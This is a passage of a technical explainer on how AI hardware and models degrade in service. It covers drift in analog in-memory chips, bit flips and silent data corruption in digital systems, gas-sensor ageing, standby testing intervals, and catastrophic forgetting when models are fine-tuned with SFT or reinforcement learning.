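Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $z$ recorded for each channel during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As the weights drift, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ no longer match the signal. If a channel's signal shrinks by 30%, the chip still divides it by the larger standard deviation from training.

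To recalibrate, the system runs 13 batches of 200 training images through the network and measures the mean and variance at each normalised layer. After each batch, it replaces part of the old statistics with the new ones, keeping a share $p = 0.015^{1/n}$ of the old, where $n$ is the number of batches. This leaves 1.5% of the original statistics after the last batch, whatever $n$ is. Recalibration doesn't change the learned values $\gamma$ and $\beta$ or require rewriting the analog weights.

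On the conductances measured from the chip, this kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day, about 0.9 points better than global compensation. Joshi and colleagues put the advantage after a year at 1.8 points, but that figure comes from a computer model of the devices. They also used the model for all their results over time on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with a thousand categories, because the chip was too small for it.

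The correction requires the system to keep 2,600 suitable images available, and it can adjust whole channels but not individual weights. Most language models use a different kind of normalisation, which computes new statistics for each input, so they have no stored averages to recalibrate.

### Idle time and calibration

Joshi and colleagues suggest running both calibrations while the chip is idle, so idle time is useful for repair if the chip stays powered. With the power off, phase-change memory keeps its contents but also keeps drifting, and no calibration can run. A system switched on after a month off could therefore answer its first request before anything has measured the drift. A busy chip that never paused for calibration would drift as far over the same month.

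Joshi and colleagues call conductance changes caused by ambient temperature a critical issue for all analog in-memory hardware. If a deployed chip is tested in a warm room in June and again in a cold room in January, the results may differ because of temperature rather than age.

An operator could also rewrite the weights from a digital copy. Katti and colleagues describe repeated reprogramming as resource-intensive, and it does not remove the need for compensation. *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Phase-Change Memory Synapses* (Nandakumar, Boybat and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the drift law in which drift restarts with every programming pulse. A freshly written device is accurate, but it is drifting at its fastest. With an exponent of 0.05, it loses 23% of its conductance between 20 seconds and one hour after programming.

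Nandakumar and colleagues used a correction based on that clock in their own experiment. They used a spiking network, whose units communicate by brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. It had to turn a recording of a speaker spelling "IBM" into pictures of the three letters by producing 987 output pulses at the right times. They stored the network's 22,176 connections in 177,408 phase-change devices, eight per connection, and simulated the units in software. After training on the chip's own devices, the network produced about 85% of the pulses within 25 milliseconds of their target times.

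The researchers then read the devices at lengthening intervals for 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days. The accuracy loss was 70% without correction and 13.6% when they multiplied all the conductances by $t^{0.035}$, where $t$ is the time since training in seconds. That factor reached 1.57 by the end. Unlike global drift compensation, this method requires no test currents, but it does require a record of the time since training ended, including any time the system was switched off. The remaining loss again came from devices that drifted at different rates.

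### Errors on a 64-core chip

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, ran much more of the computation on the chip itself. IBM's HERMES Project Chip stores up to 4.2 million weights, each in four memory devices, and performs the analog multiplications and most of the digital steps between them. An image classifier with 1.9 million weights scored 92.81% on CIFAR-10 on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software.

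That single score does not show change over time. To study ageing, Le Gallo and colleagues tracked the error of the multiplications themselves, which grew with time. Rescaling each core's output helped only in part because the exponent varies from device to device, as in the two-weight example. They estimated that the chip's precision was between that of 3-bit and 4-bit digital weights with two devices for each weight's value, and close to 3 bits with one.

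Better devices could reduce the drift itself. Nandakumar and colleagues point to a cell design with a drift exponent about ten times lower. With an exponent of 0.005 instead of 0.05, a device would keep 93% of its conductance after a year. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) also reports strongly suppressed drift in new devices, based on ten trials at each conductance level.

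### Training a network to tolerate wrong weights

Hardware-aware training prepares a network before it is written to a chip, whereas compensation corrects for drift afterward. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues start with an ordinary trained network and train it further in software. Each time the network processes a batch, they add random noise to its weights, typically 3.8% of the largest weight in the layer, to match the errors they measured on the chip. They compute the corrections from the noisy result but apply them to the clean weights. After each update they clip extreme weights, because one very large weight would force all the others into a narrow range of conductances. The resulting network depends less on the exact value of any one weight, and the same version can be used on many chips.

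Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, tested this approach on eleven networks with 0.3 to 108 million parameters. The whole study was a simulation calibrated to measurements from phase-change hardware, and it included programming errors, drift, noise and the limits of the converters. The figures below are error rates for four of the networks at two ages, with the weights not rewritten in between.

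| Network | Digital version | Ordinary training: 1 hour | Ordinary training: 1 year | Hardware-aware training: 1 hour | Hardware-aware training: 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, small images | 5.8% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9% | 32.5% | 38.2% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.6% | 47.4% | 59.8% | 28.2% | 36.1% |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.8% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 12.4% | 13.3% |

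A poor score on analog hardware is not by itself evidence of ageing. With ordinary training, the speech recogniser's error rate was already 16 points too high after an hour and rose only one more point over the rest of the year, so most of the excess error came from imprecision that was present almost from the start. DenseNet-121, by contrast, got much worse between an hour and a year, even after hardware-aware training.

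With hardware-aware training, five of the eleven networks had an accuracy loss at one hour of less than 1% of the gap between the digital version's accuracy and that of random guessing. Two still met that standard after a simulated year. Rasch and colleagues note that conductance changes by a similar fraction between one second and one hour as between one hour and one year, because the device's age grows by a factor of thousands in both cases.

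Training on drifting devices may give further protection. Joshi, He and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid In-memory Computing Architecture for the Training of Deep Neural Networks*, simulated a ResNet-32 whose weights drifted throughout training. The network showed no visible loss of accuracy in the first million seconds, nearly twelve days. After a simulated year, accuracy had fallen by 9.37% without compensation and by 0.12% with recalibrated batch normalisation.

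Those losses are far milder than the collapse within minutes on the real chip, but the chip's devices were fresh and in their fastest phase of drift. In the simulation, many devices were probably past that phase by the end of training, and the network had already learned with decaying weights. The drift even improved training accuracy, which Joshi, He and colleagues compare to the effect of weight decay.

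Katti and colleagues report a similar result from their own simulator, in which a network with weights of only +1 or −1 lost no accuracy for up to ten million seconds (116 days). They compensate for drift by rescaling the voltage pulse that reads the devices. Such results are useful for comparing designs, but the claim that accuracy holds for months depends on the device model. The measurements on chips cover one day for ResNet-32 and 4.6 days for the spiking network.

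### Resistive memory and leaking charge

Drift takes a different form in resistive memory, which stores a weight in the conductance of a layer such as a metal oxide. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model from IBM's simulation toolkit in which elapsed time adds a random shift to each conductance. The mean and standard deviation of the shift, in microsiemens, are

$$\mu(t) = 0.089\log t, \qquad \sigma(t) = 0.042\log t + 0.4118$$

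with $t$ in seconds. If the logarithm is natural, the average device has shifted by about 1.0 µS after a day and 1.5 µS after a year, while the spread has grown from 0.9 to 1.1 µS. The model then applies a further variation of about 5% between devices.

The shift does not depend on the target conductance, so multiplying every output by one factor would not undo it. If the circuit subtracts the currents of two paired devices, the average shift would cancel, but the spread would remain. *VeRA+* proposes adding small digital corrections alongside the grid to compensate.

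Memory that stores charge can lose its contents within a fraction of a second. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) presents circuits designed around gain cells, which store a number as the voltage on a capacitor and read it with a separate transistor. The charge leaks away exponentially. In simulations, the silicon version had a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so half the voltage is gone after 3.5 milliseconds and less than 1% remains after 25. Versions made with oxide semiconductors can hold a value for up to several seconds.

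These cells hold the model's attention cache rather than its weights. The cache contains intermediate results that the model computes from earlier words and reuses for each new one. The design overwrites the oldest entries as new words arrive, so short retention is tolerable while the model is generating text. If the user pauses for a minute, the cached results are lost and the system has to recompute them from the saved text, much as happens when a prompt cache expires. Leroux and colleagues included the leakage when they adapted a model to the circuits, and the adapted model performed comparably to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

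### Language models on analog chips

Recent work on larger language models has mostly dealt with noise and limited precision. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to noisy analog hardware. The adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights, while unadapted models perform worse on such hardware.

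Retraining a whole language model is expensive, so other groups leave the analog weights unchanged. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, train a small set of added weights to adapt the model to both a task and the hardware's errors, and report improvements on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters*, from IBM Research, takes a similar approach, with the added weights kept outside the analog grid. In principle, an operator could retrain these added weights as the main weights drift, without reprogramming the analog devices.

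None of these main results comes from tracking a language model over months of drift. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Rasch and colleagues, which included BERT, an older model they used to classify text. After hardware-aware training, its average error on eight language tasks was 17.4% one second after programming and 18.0% after a year, compared with 17.5% for the digital version.

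That is reassuring for classification, but a model that writes text feeds each word it produces back into its context, so an early mistake can lead to others. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) lists drift among the errors that alter analog weights and notes that researchers understand the effect of these errors on this kind of generation less well. The attention cache may need separate protection. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that adding noise to the cache made several language models much worse at predicting text.

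Few users are likely to encounter these effects yet. There seem to be no public figures on how many analog in-memory chips are in service, and the measurements above come from research prototypes. Le Gallo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that significant challenges remained before a complete analog accelerator could beat existing digital ones in both accuracy and efficiency, and in 2026 Li and colleagues still described the technology as promising. Conductance drift does not affect models stored in ordinary digital memory, although digital hardware can develop other faults while idle.

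## Faults that build up in stored, switched-off or standby equipment

Bits in ordinary digital memory can flip while the memory is on a shelf or in an idle server, but weights stored there do not drift gradually as they do on analog chips. A processor can also develop a defect that makes it miscalculate without reporting an error.

### How a stored bit flips

Most model files sit on flash drives. A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind an insulating layer, and the drive reads the data by measuring that charge. The charge leaks slowly, with or without power. The drive must distinguish two charge levels in a cell that stores one bit and sixteen in a cell that stores four, so a smaller loss can cause an error in the four-bit cell. Heat speeds up the leak, and so does wear, because each rewrite slightly damages the insulator.

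JESD218, a solid-state drive standard from the chip industry's standards body, JEDEC, requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated writing life to keep its data for a year without power at 30°C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40°C. A less worn drive, such as one that has received a model file once and little else, should keep its data for much longer. Only a powered drive can find weakening cells and rewrite them.

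When a model starts, the computer copies its weights from the drive into working memory, which holds data only while it has power. A particle of radiation can flip a bit there. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, call silent errors from such short-lived faults comparatively rare on the ground, though they could matter more in the space-based data centres that some companies propose. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) adds voltage noise and ageing components to the causes, and notes that running chips at a lower voltage can greatly increase the error rate.

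A flipped bit in working memory stays wrong until something corrects it or the computer reloads the file. A server left powered but idle for six months can accumulate errors that whole time, while restarting it every morning would load a fresh copy.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits using a format called bfloat16, with one sign bit $s$, eight bits for an exponent $E$ and seven for a fraction $M$:

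$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1+\frac{M}{128}\right)$$

A weight of 0.75 has $s=0$, $E=126$ and $M=64$. Flipping a single bit gives these values:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.754 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $2.6\times10^{38}$ |

The highest exponent bit is zero in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit to one adds 128 to the exponent. If the network multiplies the resulting weight by an input of 2, the product is too large for the format and becomes infinity. Later steps can turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every calculation that uses it.

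Experiments also show that the effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a small language model for 1,000 steps and, in a tenth of them, flipped the bit at one chosen position in some of the model's matrix multiplications. Flips in the three highest exponent bits led to NaN, and flips in the next two measurably increased the model's error. Flips in the other exponent bits, the fraction or the sign made no noticeable difference. For models answering requests rather than training, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that flips in the lowest 13 bits of a 32-bit value were almost harmless, while the top two bits were the most sensitive.

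Models compressed to 8-bit integers are less vulnerable to bit flips, because one flipped bit can shift a weight by at most half of its range. But they also use floating-point scaling factors, each shared by many weights, and a flipped bit in one of those can still do great damage.

### Error-correcting codes, checksums and scrubbing

Error-correcting codes store extra bits with the data, computed so that the pattern of a mismatch shows which bit changed. The most common codes can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect, but not correct, two. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, these codes are ineffective against three or more flipped bits and don't cover errors that arise during computation or on unprotected connections.

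Because a second flip in the same block defeats the correction, servers can run a process called scrubbing, which reads through memory at intervals and repairs single errors before another one joins them. Suppose a model occupies 1.75 billion blocks of 64 bits, or 14 gigabytes, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a flip per year. After a year without scrubbing, the expected number of blocks with two flips is

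$$\tfrac12 \times 1.75\times10^9 \times (10^{-6})^2 \approx 0.0009$$

Daily scrubbing divides this by 365, because both flips would have to happen on the same day. The calculation assumes that flips are independent, but a failing chip can corrupt several bits of a block at once, and scrubbing doesn't prevent that.

A checksum detects almost any accidental change to a file but can't repair one, so the operator also needs a second copy. Somebody has to plug in a stored drive from time to time, read the whole file and compare the checksum. Reading also carries a small risk of error. JESD218 allows consumer drives one unrecoverable error per $10^{15}$ bits read. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up about $1.1\times10^{11}$ bits, so a drive that just met this limit would have an error about once in 9,000 full readings.

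Checksums can also match when the weights are wrong. Companies often train one model on many machines, each holding an identical copy, and average the corrections that the machines compute. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that an error in computing one correction spreads through the average to every copy, so comparing the copies would show no difference.

### Processors that miscalculate without reporting an error

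*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) sorts the outcomes of hardware faults into four groups, following the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A benign fault doesn't affect the output, and a corrected fault is one that the hardware's protections repair. A detected unrecoverable error produces a warning but no correct result. In silent data corruption, the processor gives a wrong result with no warning.

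Such faults often come from manufacturing defects that appear only at certain temperatures or loads, or after enough stress. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also lists ageing circuits and aggressive voltage and frequency settings as causes. Heavy use is therefore at least as plausible a cause as idle time.

The best-known field rates come from large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training Llama 3, a language model, on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure is about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, so a server with eight of these GPUs would have one about every 50 years. The true error rate is probably higher, because these counts include only events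 that somebody noticed and traced.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and compared them, step by step, with healthy machines running the same training. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values output by one type of layer were wrong, while another machine had fewer than one wrong value in ten billion. In a separate test of single training steps, the error in the weight corrections never exceeded about 5% of their overall size.

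Over longer training, models on faulty machines reached a similar average error to those on healthy machines but ended up with different weights. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines also performed about as well as those from healthy ones, but on some machines the training error suddenly spiked, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely. This weight drift has a physical cause and happens only while the system is learning. In a frozen model, a miscalculation corrupts the current reply but doesn't change the stored weights, so moving the model to a healthy machine solves the problem.

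Some of the 15 machines passed their initial checks but began to fail after customers used them for training. Hardware can therefore go bad in service, but without a matched group of unused machines, we can't tell whether use or age was responsible. On the two worst machines, errors peaked in the first few steps of a run. Ma and colleagues think this was probably due to the heavier load at start-up. A standby machine faces the same kind of load when it takes over.

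Detection of silent data corruption during training has improved but remains partial. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. In tests on two small language models, it caught 71% of the faults injected into Llama 3.2-1B and 63% of those injected into Qwen3-0.6B. It caught fewer than half of the faults that corrupted only ten values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* notes that researchers have not studied the error patterns of real data-centre processors enough to know how closely injected faults match them.

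### Three years of gas-sensor readings

Many AI systems depend on sensors, which age even when the model's weights are intact. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements of six gases from 16 sensors at the University of California San Diego. The measurements form ten chronological batches, the last from month 36.

Each sensor has a heated metal-oxide layer whose electrical resistance changes when it is exposed to a gas. In *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019), Badawi, Ayhan and colleagues distinguish physical changes in the sensor from changes in its surroundings, such as temperature and humidity. The physical changes include ageing and "poisoning", in which the surface permanently absorbs chemicals. They report how well several classifiers trained on batches 1 and 2 identified the gases in later batches.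 The table shows the results for an ensemble of support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and a simple neural network.

| Batch | Months | Ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 87.8% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 90.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 16 | 72.1% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 44.5% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 42.5% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 29.9% | 34.0% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
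| 10 | 36 | 39.7% | 47.3% |

Random guessing would score about 17% on batch 10, which has 600 measurements of each gas. The sensor readings still differed enough between gases to identify them. When the dataset's makers trained and tested a classifier within a single batch, it scored at least 98.9% on each of the first nine batches. The readings had changed since training, so the frozen classifier's rules no longer fitted them.

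Researchers sometimes treat the last batch as a test of what happens after sensors have been switched off. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) says, citing the original dataset paper, that the experimenters deliberately left the sensors unpowered for five months and that this contaminated them. It does not date the gap, and the record has two that would fit, in months 25–29 and months 31–35. Neither the abstract of the original paper, *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), nor the repository's description mentions a switch-off, and nor does a later account from the same institute, *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015). The dates are also uncertain, because the repository lists the 36 months of data as running from January 2007 to February 2011, a span of 50 months.

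The interpretation depends on which gap is considered. Most of batch 9 comes from month 30, just after the earlier gap, and the ensemble did much better on it than on batch 8. On batch 10, after the later gap, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 20 points while the neural network's rose by 16. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve drift-correction methods, which scored between 41.7% and 66.8% on batch 10. Eleven did clearly worse on it than on batch 9, and the twelfth did about the same.

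That pattern suggests that something changed before month 36, but idleness is only one possible cause. The sensors were also six months older than in month 30. According to *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020), the experimenters exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches, so the sensors may not have been idle during gaps in the measurements. The mix of gases also changed, with toluene missing from batches 3 to 5 and making up a sixth of batch 10. The steepest losses came before either five-month gap, and the ensemble performed worst in months 22 and 23.

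Retraining on newer data helped a lot. Warner and colleagues left out toluene and trained a neural network on every earlier batch. It reached 73.7% on batch 10, which was still its lowest score on any batch. To isolate the effect of idleness, an experimenter would need matched groups of sensors of the same age, with one switched off, one running in clean air and one in regular use.

The way researchers split the data can hide sensor drift. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* reports that the original ensemble had an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 0.98 out of 1 when training and test data came from random months. It scored 0.29 when trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five.

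### Standby failure and the test interval

A backup server may wait for years before it has to take over. If a part fails in the meantime, nobody notices until the main server stops or someone runs a test. Reliability engineers measure this risk by the average unavailability $U$, the share of time the backup is broken without anyone knowing.

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of hidden faults per hour and $T$ the number of hours between tests, with any fault repaired as soon as a test finds it. The chance of a fault during one interval is about $\lambda T$. It is equally likely to occur at any point, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. This gives

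$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

At one fault per million hours:

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance that the backup is broken when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.00037 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| 10 years | 0.043 | 1 in 24 |

The equipment and its fault rate are the same in every row, so the extra risk comes entirely from leaving faults undiscovered for longer. The formula assumes a constant fault rate, which would be too optimistic for a flash drive whose cells get closer to an error each year. It also leaves out failures caused by starting up, which add a fixed risk each time the equipment is called on, however recently it was tested.

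Testing more often can make a backup less available. If each test takes the backup out of service for one hour, monthly testing adds 0.0014 to its unavailability, more than hidden faults add. With these numbers, total unavailability is lowest with one test about every two months.

Tests also miss things. Suppose monthly tests can find 90% of faults, and the remaining 10% stay hidden until the operator replaces the equipment after ten years. The average unavailability is then

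$$0.9\times0.00037 + 0.1\times0.044 \approx 0.0047$$

This is slightly worse than a perfect test once a year. Broadening the test would help far more than running it every week.

### Testing an AI component that has been waiting

A frozen model suits a known-answer test, in which the operator saves inputs with their correct outputs and reruns them later. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that does this with a small training run, comparing the results with values computed in advance. The provider runs its tests when it installs a machine and whenever a customer returns one. It can test only machines that no customer is using, so it has a chance to find a fault when a machine is idle but may have to wait months if the machine is in a long training run.

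For a language model, the test should compare the output probabilities as well as the text, because a damaged weight can change these probabilities without changing the chosen word. The operator also has to keep the software and batch size fixed, since changing either can alter the results even on hardware that has no fault. A pass shows that the file loads, the software runs and the processor gets the test's calculations right.

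A test right after a restart can't rule out a fault that comes and goes. In a study by Ma and colleagues, three of the 15 faulty machines made no errors in a layer-by-layer comparison, but two of those three produced errors of about 0.2% in the weight corrections when training a larger model. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, independently each time, a hundred test runs have a 37% chance of missing it. A test right after a restart also misses faults that need long uptime to develop, such as clock errors.

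Saved inputs also bypass the sensors. If an operator replayed readings from batch 1 in month 36, the gas classifier would give the same answers as on the day it was trained, even though it would misidentify most of the gases in front of the sensors. To detect those errors, the operator has to release a known gas into the chamber. Changes in the world are harder to test for, because the saved answers can be out of date too. For example, a language model that still names last year's office-holder would pass a test written last year.

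## Training experiments: how networks that keep learning lose unused skills

Even on sound hardware, a network can lose an unused skill if it keeps training on something else. Suppose a company retrains its customer-service model every night on that day's conversations, and for three months no customer asks for a refund. If the model then handles refunds badly, the likely cause is the roughly ninety rounds of training on other subjects.

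### Forgetting in a network with two weights

A network that computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is large enough to show how this happens. Task A asks for the answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), and the weights (1, 0) solve it. Task B asks for 0 when the input is (1, 1), but those weights give 1. Training on B corrects them by gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(y-y^*)\,x$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer and 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Both inputs in task B are 1, so each update lowers both weights by the same amount.

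| Updates on B | Weights | Answer to B (should be 0) | Answer to A (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.90, −0.10) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | (0.66, −0.34) | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 20 | (0.51, −0.49) | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The weights settle at (0.5, −0.5), where the network solves B but its answer to A is half what it was. The result would be the same whether a computer ran all 20 updates in a microsecond or ran one a month.

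The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, and alternating between the tasks would lead to them. Training on B alone stops at (0.5, −0.5), the solution to B nearest the starting point, because there are no examples of A to move the weights further. The tasks interfere only because both use the first input. If task B had used the input (0, 1), training on it would have left $w_1$ unchanged.

### Weight decay on unused weights

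Many training recipes also use weight decay, which works like leakage in adaptive control and gradually shrinks any weight that the current data don't need. If each step removes 0.0001 of the weight, the share left after $n$ steps is

$$0.9999^{\,n} \approx e^{-n/10{,}000}$$

This gives 37% after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. In the two-weight network, decay would then erase the half of the answer to A that survived. Any weights of the form $(c, -c)$ solve B, so training on B doesn't stop $c$ from shrinking. After 10,000 more steps, the answer to A would fall from 0.5 to 0.18.

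The decay rate depends heavily on the learning rate, because AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, multiplies its decay setting by the learning rate at each step. A setting of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.001 gives the 0.0001 used above. With a learning rate of 0.00001, which is more typical for adapting a finished model, an unused weight keeps 99% of its value after 10,000 steps. Most forgetting in short training runs therefore probably comes from the new task's gradients rather than from weight decay.

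### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers usually trace the study of catastrophic forgetting to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen, who called it the sequential learning problem. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a small language model with 2 million parameters. They trained it on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

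Developers adapt large language models mainly in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes supplied correct answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one task, then tested it on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. For SFT, a much larger Llama model supplied the answers. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

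| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
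| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to RL's use of answers that the current model has just written. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new training answers before each pass through the data. Using answers that the model wrote only once, before training began, did not reduce forgetting as much.

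Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a related explanation. A new task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to find one that stays close to the original model, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives fairly often. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

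This measure is zero if both models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. For the small network, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting less reliably. This can happen in the two-weight network, where (1, −1) is further from the starting weights than (0.5, −0.5) but loses nothing on task A. Shenfeld and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish these two solutions, because it is taken on task B, where both give the same answer. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

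Longer sequences of tasks resemble long service more closely. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on seven tasks in turn. With SFT, final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best score. With an RL method called GRPO, it averaged 2.3 points below. Accuracy on science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

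GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the scores don't change the weights, whereas SFT keeps moving the model towards the supplied answer. Lai and colleagues think this is why GRPO interferes less with old skills, though they have not proved it.

Their comparison of SFT and RL was somewhat uneven. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, and RL learned much less on one task, questions about pathology images, where it scored 41.3% to SFT's 62.2%. Learning the tasks in sequence also does not explain all of the loss. SFT's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after the model learned the seven tasks in turn, but it also fell to 33.2% when the model learned all seven together. Shenfeld and colleagues addressed the learning-rate problem by training dozens of models at different settings,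 and RL still kept more of the old skills when both methods did equally well on the new task.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such tests can be too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its training data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five tasks released in 2025, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With the best standard RL method, average accuracy fell from 70.1% when measured just after each task to 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. These averages include the last task, after which there was no more training to cause forgetting. On the other four, the average loss was about 18 points for RL and 28 for SFT.

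RL can cause a great deal of forgetting, although it caused less than SFT even here. Several smaller comparisons also favor RL. *TSRL* (2026) trained agents on three simulated environments in turn and found that pure RL preserved the earlier skills best. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following after RL. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little, but forgetting returned when the researchers switched to SFT.

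### Losses in released models

Forgetting looks milder in models that developers have released. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 of these models with the versions they were trained from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, because gains on other questions can offset these losses in an average score.

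Some answers change by luck, so they subtracted the share expected from guessing. With $k$ choices per question, and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after, that share is

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

If a model scores 70% on a four-choice test both before and after training, guessing alone would change 3% of its answers from right to wrong. After correcting for guessing, Harmon and colleagues found that most training stages caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. In training for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning behaved so similarly that the researchers did not separate them.

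Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to produce an answer it still stores. One coding model could answer a question about a US president and then continue writing code, which made the answer hard for the test software to find. They cite other work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost. The user goes without the ability in either case, but a new prompt is much cheaper than new training.

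### Replay of old data

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples into new training, which requires the operator to still have them. This would take the two-weight network to (1, −1). In a three-task test by Lai and colleagues, replaying old data at a ratio of 25% reduced SFT's forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8, while RL without replay lost 0.4 points.

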